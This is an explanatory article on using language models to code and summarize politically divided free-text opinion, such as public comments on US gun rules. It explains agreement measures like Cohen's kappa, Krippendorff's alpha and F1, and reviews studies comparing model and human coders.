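# Can Language Models Be Trusted to Code and Summarize Politically Divided Opinion?

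## What coding and summarizing political free text involve

Governments and survey researchers often ask people to give their opinions in their own words, through open survey questions, public consultations and requests for comment on proposed regulations. The answers are called free-text responses. There can be thousands of them, so someone has to code or summarize them before officials and researchers can use them. Coding means assigning each response to one or more categories, such as "supports the proposal" or "worries about cost". Summarizing means describing what the respondents said as a group. For decades people did both jobs by hand. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing share of this work, including on subjects that divide people by party, such as guns, abortion and immigration.

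### Why ask for words

A tick-box question offers only the answers its author thought of. It counts supporters and opponents cheaply, but it doesn't show why someone ticked "oppose". They may object to the cost of a law, to how police would enforce it, or to the government's authority to pass it. An open question lets them explain their reason. Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) write in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* that open questions give deeper insight into how people think and act, but questionnaires contain few of them because coding the answers takes so much time and money.

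In US rulemaking, the process by which federal agencies write regulations, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite "data, views, or arguments" from anyone, and answer the significant comments. Commenters need free text because a tick-box can record a view but not data or an argument. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) assembles 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026 and uses language models to label their content. About 30 percent had technical content, such as a cited statute or a point about a specific provision. When an agency added a new provision to a final rule, it directly adopted wording from 26 percent of the comments matched to that provision. For provisions that the agency modified, the figure was 11 percent. Arguments also varied by type of commenter. Industry groups framed 63 percent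 of their claims around economic costs and benefits, and law firms framed 67 percent around legal authority, while labor unions wrote most often about safety.

The count means something different in a survey than in a consultation. With a well-drawn survey sample, a researcher can use the share of respondents who hold a view to estimate the share in the whole population. Consultation comments come from whoever chose to write, so 62 percent support among commenters is weak evidence of how much of the public agrees. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they received, and that a large total can hide the few substantive comments that would help an agency improve its rule.

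### How much text there is, and who uses AI on it

Marcum and Paine found that regulations.gov, the main federal portal, published an average of about 279,000 rulemaking comments a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Much of the growth came from a small number of proposals that attracted organized campaigns. These figures exclude agencies with their own comment systems, notably the Federal Communications Commission, which accounts for 30.6 million of the comments in DOCKET.

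Agencies had used AI to categorize public comments for years before the current administration, according to ProPublica. Spangher and colleagues count at least seven federal agencies that report AI tools for comment analysis. This count is a minimum because it relies partly on agencies' 2024 inventories, and more recent examples are easy to find. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported in August that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2026), an inventory from GAO, Congress's audit office, includes a tool that groups regulations.gov comments by theme.

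Other cases are plans or allegations. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, notes that the White House budget office has explored using AI to sort comments into topic "buckets". It also describes a 2025 lawsuit over the Department of Education's apparent use of AI to review and answer comments. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports 3,611 federal uses of AI in 2025. That figure counts tools and projects, most of them unrelated to comments, and doesn't measure how much public comment models have processed. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked the public for information on how agencies handle comments.

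### From a pile of comments to a summary

Suppose a government proposes a gun law and receives 1,000 comments. Of the writers, 620 support the law, 330 oppose it, and 50 think the matter belongs to local government. Because the example is invented, we know every writer's true position and can use it for comparison, which is almost never possible with real comments.

Real gun rules produce similar patterns on a larger scale. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) received nearly 388,000 comments in 90 days on a rule about who needs a license to deal in firearms. According to the campaign site Smoking Gun, about 258,000 comments (67 percent) supported the rule, 99,000 (26 percent) opposed it, and the rest were outside its scope. In May 2026, ATF proposed removing the rule's changes and opened another 90-day comment period.

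The work starts with collecting the responses and deciding whether to count form letters, which an organization writes and many people submit. That decision can reverse the result. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Amendment Roundup*, form letters made up more than 252,000 of the comments supporting the gun-dealer rule and about 80,000 of those opposing it. Without them, 5,140 supporting and 18,810 opposing comments remain, so the majority shifts from support to opposition. Either total may be right to report, depending on whether the reader wants to know how many people took part or how many wrote their own argument. Agency staff have to choose between the totals whether or not a language model does the later work, though software can help by grouping near-identical texts.

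The next step is to write the codebook, a list of categories with definitions and rules for applying them. Traditionally, researchers read a sample of responses and draft the categories, or adapt a list from earlier work. Von der Heyde and colleagues, who studied why Germans take part in surveys, used an adapted scheme of 22 categories, including one for people who gave no reason and one for meaningful answers that fit nowhere else. In theme generation, a language model instead proposes categories from the responses, and people then edit the list. For the 1,000 comments, a minimal codebook would contain "support", "oppose" and "local control", and perhaps codes for the reasons people give.

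Coding by hand is slow. Contractors once photocopied comments, cut them apart and sorted the pieces, according to the law professor Cary Coglianese, cited in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026). In the German study, two survey researchers independently coded 5,072 responses, and a more senior expert settled their disagreements. In Britain, teams of civil servants often take many months to read responses, sort them by theme and count them, or departments pay outside firms to do it, according to DSIT's *Consult*, a 2025 government record of a consultation tool that ran on GPT-4o. When a model does the coding, a program sends it each response with the codebook and stores the code it returns. In the consultation tools, this is called theme mapping. Staff may check every code, a sample of them, or none.

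Counting the codes is then simple arithmetic, which a spreadsheet does equally well in either process, but every coding error carries over into the totals. When von der Heyde and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo without further training on the task, the models coded some categories much better than others, so the totals gave a different picture of why people answer surveys.

Officials have traditionally written the summary themselves. In 2018 ATF banned bump stocks, attachments that let a semiautomatic rifle keep firing after a single pull of the trigger. The Firearm Blog reported that the final rule listed 119,264 comments in support, 66,182 opposed and 657 in neither group. The rule, *Bump-Stock-Type Devices* (2018), discusses general support first, then supporters' specific reasons, general opposition, specific objections, and suggested alternatives. A reader can therefore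 find an argument without knowing how many people made it.

A language model can write such a summary from the codes and counts, from the comments themselves, or from both. An official can also paste in the comments and ask for a summary, which the model can produce without a codebook, codes or counts. This is fast, but it leaves no intermediate results to inspect. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, warns that an agency may find it hard to validate a model's review of a large comment record without repeating the review.

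### Why politically divided text is hard to code

Someone who responds to a gun law with "Great, I'm sure the gangs will be first in line to obey" opposes the law. Read literally, the comment praises the law and predicts that people will follow it. Recognizing this kind of irony requires knowing which arguments each side usually makes, and so does understanding slang. For example, a gun owner who writes "lost all mine in a boating accident" is repeating a joke about refusing to tell the government which guns they own.

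Slogans cause a related difficulty. "Shall not be infringed" quotes the Second Amendment without mentioning the proposed law, but almost any American coder would read it as opposition. That inference is usually right, but it rests on the coder's knowledge of politics rather than on the answer itself. Very short answers give the coder even less evidence. "Enough!" could come from a parent tired of shootings or a gun owner tired of new laws.

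Some people support one measure and oppose another: "Background checks, fine. A list of who owns what, never." If the law contains both measures and the codebook allows only one code per comment, the coder has to discard half of the answer. The two sides can also use the same words for different things. To many supporters of regulation, "gun safety" means tighter laws, while to many owners it means training and a locked cabinet. A coder who gives every mention the same code will report common ground that may not exist.

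The sides also differ in how they write. The Trace, a newsroom that covers gun violence, analyzed a sample of individually written comments on bump-stock regulation. Opponents' comments were 45 percent longer on average and more often mentioned the technical aspects of a gun, the rulemaking process and the Constitution. Supporters were much more likely to mention the mass shooting in Las Vegas. Even a model with no political leaning will make more mistakes on one side's comments if it handles long comments worse than short ones, or legal arguments better than personal stories.

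### Four things "trusted" could mean

One of the 50 invented comments that favor local control reads, "What suits the city doesn't suit us. Let each county decide." If the codebook offers only "support" and "oppose", two coders working separately and a language model may all choose "oppose", because the writer plainly does not want this law. On this comment they would have perfect intercoder reliability, meaning that coders working independently with the same codebook assign the same code. But if the government wanted "oppose" to record opposition to restricting guns, all three would be wrong, since the writer might welcome a strict county ordinance. Intercoder reliability therefore does not establish validity, which is whether the codes capture the intended concept.

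Adding a "local control" category fixes the code for that comment but does not make error rates equal across political sides. Suppose that 33 of the 330 opponents write sarcastically, no supporters do, and the model takes all the sarcasm literally but codes everything else correctly. It then gets 967 of the 1,000 comments right, including the one about counties, for an accuracy of 96.7 percent. But it has miscoded one in ten opponents and no supporters, and reported support rises from 620 to 653. This is partisan skew, a difference in error rates between responses from different political sides, and it does not show up in the overall accuracy figure.

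A model could code every comment correctly and still write this summary: "Most commenters supported the law, citing public safety. About a third opposed it, citing constitutional rights." Both sentences may be true, but the summary omits the county comment and the other 49 about local control. It fails on coverage, which is whether, and how fully, a summary contains a given position. A model could also miscode most of the 50 and still mention local control in its summary because a few of the comments are vividly written.

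How much coverage 50 people deserve depends partly on what the summary is for. In a short report on a survey, a writer might reasonably give 5 percent of respondents a clause, or leave them out. Omissions are riskier in rulemaking, because a single comment can raise a point that the agency has to answer. Ascher and Lewis (2026), in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, cite a federal appeals court's warning that an agency relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach its duty to consider the comments. They see a risk that an agency would also breach this duty by accepting a model's analysis without scrutiny.

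To check validity, skew or coverage, someone first has to decide what each comment means, and on divided subjects people may dispute that. Measuring agreement takes only two sets of codes and a formula, which helps explain why studies of coding so often begin with it.

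## How agreement between coders is measured

Of the same 1,000 invented comments on the gun law, 620 support it, 330 oppose it and 50 favor local control. Suppose the codebook has one category for each position. A careful human coder codes all 1,000 comments correctly, while a language model codes 30 of the 50 local-control comments as "oppose" and gets the rest right.

| Human coder | Model: support | Model: oppose | Model: local control | Total |
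|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 620 | 0 | 0 | 620 |
| Oppose | 0 | 330 | 0 | 330 |
| Local control | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 620 | 360 | 20 | 1,000 |

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of responses to which both coders give the same code:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{responses with the same code from both coders}}{\text{all responses}}$$

Agreement here is 970 out of 1,000, or 97 percent. But coders can reach high agreement on this measure by chance. If two people each labeled a random 95 percent of comments "oppose" and the rest "support", without reading any, they would still agree on about 90 percent.

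Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the largest amount above chance that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The chance term, $p_e$, comes from how often each coder uses each category. The human puts 62 percent of the comments under "support", 33 percent under "oppose" and 5 percent under "local control". The model's shares are 62, 36 and 2 percent. Multiplying the two shares for each category and adding the products gives

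$$p_e = 0.62 \times 0.62 + 0.33 \times 0.36 + 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.504$$

and so kappa is (0.97 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.94. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. "Chance" has a narrow meaning here: each coder hands out codes at random but keeps the same totals. No real coder works that way, so it is only a baseline for comparison.

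### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa compares two coders who have both coded every response. Many projects have three or more coders, each of whom codes only part of the collection. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed alpha to cover such cases. Its formula uses disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For unordered categories such as "support" and "oppose", every mismatch counts as 1 and every match as 0. On an ordered scale, such as one from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", a disagreement counts more the further apart the two codes are.

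Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out the calculation. The first step is to pair up the codes that different coders gave to the same response. A response with only one code drops out, since there is nothing to compare it with. The remaining codes from all coders then go into a single pool, and $D_e$ is the probability that two codes drawn from the pool differ:

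$$D_e = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of codes in the pool and $n_c$ the number of times code $c$ appears there. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two coders give ten items a 0 or a 1 and agree on six of them. The pool holds 14 zeros and 6 ones, so $D_e$ is 0.442. $D_o$ is 0.4, and alpha is only 0.095. Agreement of 60 percent turns out to be barely better than chance.

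For the gun comments, the pool contains 1,240 codes for "support", 690 for "oppose" and 70 for "local control". Alpha is 0.94, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

Kappa and alpha differ when one coder uses a category more than the other does. Suppose two coders sort 100 comments into "support" and "oppose" and disagree on 20. If the disagreements split equally and each coder labels 50 comments "support", kappa is 0.60. If the first coder chose "support" in all 20 disagreements, so that one coder has 60 "support" labels and the other has 40, kappa rises to 0.62. Alpha is 0.60 in both cases because it pools the two coders' labels, and the pooled totals are the same. It is odd for a score to improve when the disagreements all lean one way, especially in a study looking for partisan skew. Krippendorff (1992), in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis*, objects that kappa behaves like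 a measure of agreement near 1 but more like a correlation near 0. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, propose alpha as the standard measure. The gap is usually small, though, and the choice of coefficient matters less than which responses and categories are included in the calculation.

### Precision, recall and F1

Kappa and alpha treat all coders equally, whereas precision and recall take one set of codes as the correct reference and test the other against it, one category at a time. Both use three counts: true positives (TP), responses that have the code in both sets; false positives (FP), responses that have it only in the tested set; and false negatives (FN), responses that have it only in the reference set.

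$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For local control, the model has 20 true positives, no false positives and 30 false negatives, so its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 40 percent. The F1 score is 0.57, below the ordinary average of 0.70, because F1 is a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two numbers. For "oppose", recall is 100 percent, precision is 92 percent and F1 is 0.96.

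Researchers often want one F1 score for a whole codebook. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores, so the 50 local-control comments count as much as the 620 in support. In the example, macro F1 is 0.84, but weighting each category by its size gives 0.96 for the same codes. Readers therefore need to know which average was used to interpret an overall F1 score.

Another version is for responses that can hold several codes. The writer of "Background checks, fine. A list of who owns what, never." supports one measure and opposes another. If $T_i$ is the set of correct codes for response $i$ and $M_i$ the set that the model returned, then

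$$F_{1,i} = \frac{2\,|T_i \cap M_i|}{|T_i| + |M_i|} \qquad \text{average } F_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_{1,i}$$

where $|T_i \cap M_i|$ is the number of codes in both sets and $N$ the number of responses. If the model returns only the code for opposing the list, it scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or 0.67, on this comment. When neither set contains any codes, the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers have to decide whether that counts as a success. This average gives every response the same weight, so a code that few people hold hardly affects it. When every response has exactly one code, it equals percent agreement, which is 97 percent for the gun comments.

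For real comments, nobody has a list of the writers' true positions, so researchers usually treat human codes as correct. A recall of 40 percent then means that the model reproduced 40 percent of the human's codes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, point out that this comparison cannot show whether a mismatch occurs because the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow both readings.

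### What counts as a good score

Under Krippendorff's cut-offs, which are the best known, researchers should have an alpha of at least 0.80 before they rely on the data, and may draw tentative conclusions from 0.667 upward. Both numbers come from a content-analysis project of the late 1960s, for which Krippendorff wrote the first program to compute alpha. The team reported variables with a reliability above 0.8 and used those between 0.67 and 0.8 only with great caution. Krippendorff offered the same rule as a guideline in his 1980 textbook, and its use spread.

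The cut-offs began as one team's policy and were not derived from a theorem. How much disagreement a study can tolerate depends on how its codes will be used. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) questioned whether 0.8 suited computational linguistics, because researchers in that field no longer used coded data to correlate two variables, as content analysts had in the 1970s. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the widely used text-coding program ATLAS.ti, gives sample sizes for minimum alphas of 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900 and leaves users to choose among them.

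For kappa, many authors quote a verbal scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary. The statistician Joseph Fleiss used "excellent" for values above 0.75 and "fair to good" from 0.40 to 0.75. A kappa of 0.70 is therefore "substantial" to Landis and Koch, "fair to good" to Fleiss, and enough only for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's rule. According to the statistics site AgreeStat, such standards are likely to differ between fields. How to read a value also depends on the coefficient. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio favor versions of alpha that weight some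 disagreements more than others, but warn that their values are even harder to interpret.

### How a good overall score can hide a minority position

By any of these standards the model did very well on the gun comments, with agreement of 97 percent and a kappa and alpha of 0.94. Yet it coded 60 percent of the comments favoring local control as opposing the law. An official who relied on these codes would report that 2 percent of commenters wanted local control and 36 percent opposed the law, when the correct figures were 5 and 33 percent. Errors on the local control comments can't lower the overall scores much, because 950 of the 1,000 comments belong to the other two categories. Even if the model had coded all 50 as opposing the law, kappa would be 0.90.

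The loss shows up when kappa covers that category alone. Sort the comments into "local control" and "anything else". Agreement is still 97 percent, because the same 30 comments are wrong, but chance agreement is now much higher:

$$p_e = 0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.932$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.97 - 0.932}{1 - 0.932} \approx 0.56$$

That score is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale and too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. An overall score can pass every threshold even when the coding misses most of the responses that express a minority position, so a study of divided opinion needs a separate score for each category.

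Kappa for the category is still not enough, because it doesn't show whether a model undercounts or overcounts a position. The first model makes support for local control look less than half its true size. A model that found all 50 local-control comments and wrongly added 70 others would also score about 0.56, but it would make that support look more than twice its true size. Precision and recall distinguish these two kinds of error.

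### Why rare codes can get low scores

Conversely, two coders can agree on nearly every response and still get a poor kappa or alpha if the code is rare. For local control, chance alone accounts for 93.2 percent agreement, which leaves only 6.8 percentage points for agreement beyond chance. Each additional percentage point of disagreement therefore lowers kappa by about 0.15, compared with 0.02 for a code that applies to half the responses.

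Nakamura and colleagues compared human coders on 14 political science tasks. Raw agreement was 88 percent for "fiscal policy" and 90 percent for "commercial issues", but alpha was 0.73 for fiscal policy and 0.37 for commercial issues, a much rarer category. In all four tasks where fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85 percent and alpha was below 0.45.

Such a low score calls for caution partly because it rests on very few responses. If two coders each find five local-control comments in a sample of 100, and three of those comments are the same, agreement is 96 percent and kappa is 0.58. If one more of the five were the same, kappa would be 0.79.

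A low kappa is informative even when the coders agree on most comments. Most comments in the sample obviously have nothing to do with local control, and agreeing on those is no evidence that the coders can recognize the ones that do. Some statisticians still regard low scores at high agreement as a defect of the formula and have proposed coefficients with a different chance term. The F1 score is a useful check because it leaves out the responses to which neither coder gave the code. It is the same whichever coder serves as the reference, so it also works for two human coders. For local control in the main example, F1 is 0.57, very close to the kappa of 0.56.

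### How the choice of validation sample changes the score

Researchers seldom have human codes for a whole collection, so they test the model on a sample. If a code is rare, a random sample contains few examples of it. Adding responses that the model has already flagged provides more examples but can badly distort the result.

In the gun example, suppose an auditor takes all 20 comments that the model coded as local control and adds 80 at random from the other 980. The model missed 30 comments among those 980, but the 80 will probably include only two or three of them. Recall in the sample will be about 89 percent and kappa for the category about 0.93, compared with true figures of 40 percent and 0.56. The auditor can correct for this by counting each of the 80 comments 12.25 times, since each stands for that many in the collection. The estimate of recall then depends almost entirely on two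 or three comments, which is one reason auditors need to plan sample size carefully.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a validation in unusual detail. In two experiments, people read or co-wrote stories about science funding cuts or a cyberattack on satellites, then described in their own words what had and hadn't been effective. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, coded whether each response showed that the person's attitude was settled beforehand. It found this in only 10.3 percent of responses.

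Two human raters wrote the codebook, calibrated it over three rounds of 20 responses and made no changes after that. For the validation, they coded 200 new responses without discussing them or seeing the model's codes. The researchers drew 100 of these at random from the whole collection. To get enough positive cases, they drew the other 100 from responses the model had already coded with an earlier prompt, taking 55 it had flagged and 45 it hadn't. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of coders, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

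| Pair of coders | All 200 responses | The 100 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A and Rater B | 0.83 (0.74 to 0.90) | 0.80 (0.56 to 0.96) |
| Model and Rater A | 0.91 (0.83 to 0.96) | 0.71 (0.39 to 0.93) |
| Model and Rater B | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.89) | 0.66 (0.39 to 0.86) |

On all 200 responses, the model seems to match the humans about as well as they match each other. Its kappas are clearly lower on the random half, but this doesn't mean it coded those responses much worse. Its raw agreement with Rater A was 96 percent on the full set and 95 percent on the random half, and its agreement with Rater B rose from 91.5 to 93 percent. Much of the fall in kappa comes from the rarity of the code, which each coder gave to about 30 percent of the full set but only 9 to 13 percent of the random half.

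The random half has the same mix of responses as the full collection, so its kappas are the better guide to how the model performed there. But they are very imprecise. An interval from 0.39 to 0.93 runs from "fair" to "almost perfect", so we can't tell from these data whether the model was a worse coder than the two humans. Ashkinaze and colleagues published both sets of figures, and a reader who saw only the 0.91 would have been far too confident.

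### Why agreement is not validity

The model agreed more closely with Rater A, who had turned the codebook into the model's prompt, than with Rater B. The model may have followed Rater A's reading of the codebook as well as its rules. Similarly, Krippendorff warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that agreement among human coders is deceptively high when they are close acquaintances, have had undocumented training, or settle doubtful cases by consensus.

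Krippendorff distinguishes stability (a coder repeats the same codes later), replicability (independent coders reach the same codes) and accuracy (the codes match a trusted standard). Getting identical codes from two runs of a model shows only stability. Kappa and alpha measure replicability when the coders work independently. Most readers care about accuracy, but a trusted standard rarely exists, and if one existed for every response, the responses would not need coding.

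Two coders can agree because they make the same mistake. If a second model also filed the same 30 local-control comments under "oppose", the kappa between the two models would be a perfect 1, but each would still have a recall of 40 percent. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, found a similar problem when testing 59 inexpensive models in September 2025 on invented social media posts about academic research. One post expressed delight at a result that held up "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". Only 12 models recognized the sarcasm, and the other 47 agreed with one another in wrongly coding the post as genuine praise. In the balanced part of the test, the models found an average of 52 percent of the sarcastic posts and at least 93 percent of the posts in every other category. The best models caught nearly all the sarcasm.

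Haman also used agreement to set the reference codes. A post entered the test only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same code, which Haman then checked. The best inexpensive models matched these codes at least 97 to 99 percent of the time. Because the test excluded every post on which the three stronger models differed, those scores give little information about borderline cases.

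A codebook can also raise agreement while lowering validity. Nakamura and colleagues observe that counting a keyword is perfectly repeatable but usually misses much of the concept the researcher had in mind. They add that forcing unclear texts into one category can have the same effect, as when the codebook offered only "support" and "oppose" for the comment about letting each county decide.

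## How closely models match human coders when given a codebook

A language model receives a prompt, which is a text containing the codebook, the response to be coded, and instructions on how to answer. Two teams can get different codes from the same model and the same responses because they wrote different prompts.

### What the model receives and returns

*Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the German study described earlier, includes the full prompt. The prompt tells the model that it is a survey expert classifying people's reasons for taking part in a survey, and lists the 22 categories in a new random order each time so that no category gains from its position. The model must choose exactly one category, make its best guess in hard cases, and give no explanation. The researchers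 sent each response separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

Category names alone are often not enough to define political concepts for a model. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) proposes a fixed format for each category: a label, a short definition, notes on what does and doesn't belong, and examples of both. In a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, for instance, a clash doesn't count as a riot if one of the groups is a police force. For the invented gun law, the entry for "local control" might include comments from people who want counties to decide and exclude those from people who simply want a weaker law. Halterman and Keith give the model all the categories at once, because some only make sense next to others. A model given only the entry for "assassination" might apply it to a drone strike, which has its own category.

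A program turns the model's text reply into a code and can reject replies that break the codebook's rules. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) describes such a check in a survey of students. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash independently coded the free-text answers, and a program confirmed, for example, that they had not combined codes that must stand alone. The three models returned identical sets of codes for 445 of 756 answers, or 58.9 percent, and the researchers accepted these directly, without comparing them in detail with human coding.

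Even a single model does not always give the same response the same code. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's replies are, and at zero it should give the same reply every time. In the German study, Mistral NeMo did so, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 came close. Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, found that more than 99 percent of codes stayed the same at temperature zero. GPT-5.2 doesn't offer that setting, and any two of its three runs agreed on only 92 to 94 percent of responses. At that rate, 60 to 80 of the 1,000 gun comments would be coded differently from one run to the next.

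The plainest ways of improving a prompt seem to work best. *CatLLM* (2026), the guide to a free coding package of the same name, reports that detailed descriptions of the categories raised accuracy more than anything else. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help. Having it check its own codes took about four times as many requests and lowered accuracy, mainly because the model withdrew correct codes. Nakamura and colleagues found that explicit classification rules mattered more than telling the model what role to play.

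### Fourteen political science tasks

The human comparisons from Nakamura and colleagues in the previous section were part of a larger test of 13 models. They took 13 published studies from three leading political science journals and added one on climate change as a security issue, a concept they expected to be rare in the models' training data. They chose one category from each study and drew 100 texts at random. Each coder decided only whether the category applied.

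The 13 models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and anyone can download seven of them. The human coders were the three authors, all doctoral students trained in political science. They used the same codebooks as the models and didn't discuss difficult cases. Most of the original studies had not published their codebooks, so the team reconstructed them from the articles with help from GPT-5.5.

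| Category | Texts | Human alpha | Average agreement between two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Messages in a laboratory election | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | Survey answers on climate action | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | World Bank loan conditions | 0.73 | 88% |
| Finance | European Parliament vote summaries | 0.64 | 86% |
| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | 0.46 | 85% |
| Climate security | United Nations speeches | 0.43 | 87% |
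| Gun control | Texts about gun politics | 0.41 | 72% |
| Western dysfunction | State media video descriptions | 0.39 | 89% |
| Fund allocation | Speeches in Indian village assemblies | 0.38 | 85% |
| Commercial issues | Interviews with US diplomats | 0.37 | 90% |
| Art of rulership | Medieval political advice | 0.36 | 75% |
| Adversary's domestic politics | Advice to US leaders in Cold War crises | 0.27 | 64% |
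| Smoking ban enforcement | Newspaper paragraphs | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | −0.02 | 53% |

In the seven tasks where the human coders agreed more with one another, their average alpha was 0.61. The 12 models other than Mistral 7B, the oldest, had average alphas with the humans of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven tasks, the humans' average alpha was only 0.28, and the same 12 models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

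A model can agree with people more than they agree among themselves. If three people each depart from the usual reading of a category, but on different texts, a model that mostly keeps to the usual reading will match each of them better than they match one another.

A model can match these human coders and still fall short of the usual standard for reliable coding. Only three of the 14 human alphas exceed 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, and only one exceeds 0.80. The best model average in the easier half, 0.64, is also below 0.667. On gun control, pairs of coders agreed on an average of 72 percent of the texts, although all three coders had graduate training in politics. Even if a model codes as well as they do, an official would have good reason not to publish a table based on its codes.

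### Texts that divide both people and models

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether the models had trouble with the same texts as the human coders. They set aside one of the three human coders at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. In the easier tasks, the models matched the coder who was set aside on about 89 percent of clear texts and 66 percent of ambiguous ones. In the harder tasks, the figures were 81 and 65 percent.

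When three human coders choose between two codes, any disagreement is a two-to-one split. In those cases, the models sided with the majority about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time if they had chosen at random.

The models also disagreed more with one another on these texts. If $p$ is the share of the 13 models that say the category applies to a text, their disagreement is

$$\text{Gini impurity} = 2p(1-p)$$

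which is roughly the chance that two models picked at random give different codes. In the easier tasks, it rose from 0.075 when the three humans were unanimous to 0.250 when they split. In the harder tasks, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts and the coding rules. But some texts may be hard and still have a right answer, as sarcastic comments usually do. To check, the team asked five political scientists with relevant expertise to code 20 texts each from the climate security or fiscal policy task. These experts agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on the texts that divided the models least, but only 60 percent of the time on those that divided them most. If the texts had only been difficult, the experts should have agreed more often. The test was small, though, and neither task involved the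 irony or slang common in comments on gun laws.

The team also recruited 165 American crowd workers, people who do short online tasks for pay, and gave each 20 texts from one task. The workers were much less reliable than the models. In the two tasks that the doctoral students coded, crowd workers matched the students on 66 percent of the texts where the models' answers varied least, compared with 96 percent for the models.

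Better instructions reduced the disagreement. For the category about an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between the humans and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. The humans had already coded the same 100 texts once, so familiarity may explain part of their gain. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that rewriting a vague codebook can improve agreement more than switching between recent models.

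The human benchmark was probably low. The three coders had no training on the tasks, no practice round, and no chance to reconcile their readings, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. However, in three of the studies, the coders disagreed with the original human coders no more than they disagreed with each other. So the models matched careful readers, but the study doesn't show that they would match a trained coding team.

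The results also apply only loosely to surveys and consultations. Of the 14 tasks, only the one on taxes used survey answers, in which people in ten countries described what acting on climate change would mean for them personally. Each task required a yes-or-no decision about one category, whereas an agency often has to choose among dozens.

### Results on survey answers

In the German study, the two human coders reached a kappa of 0.91. Von der Heyde and colleagues then tested three models against the final human codes. They did most runs in November 2024 and those in the last row below in January 2025. The scores are macro F1.

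| What the model had | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Names and descriptions | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Names and one example each | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Names, after fine-tuning | 0.87 | not tested | not tested |

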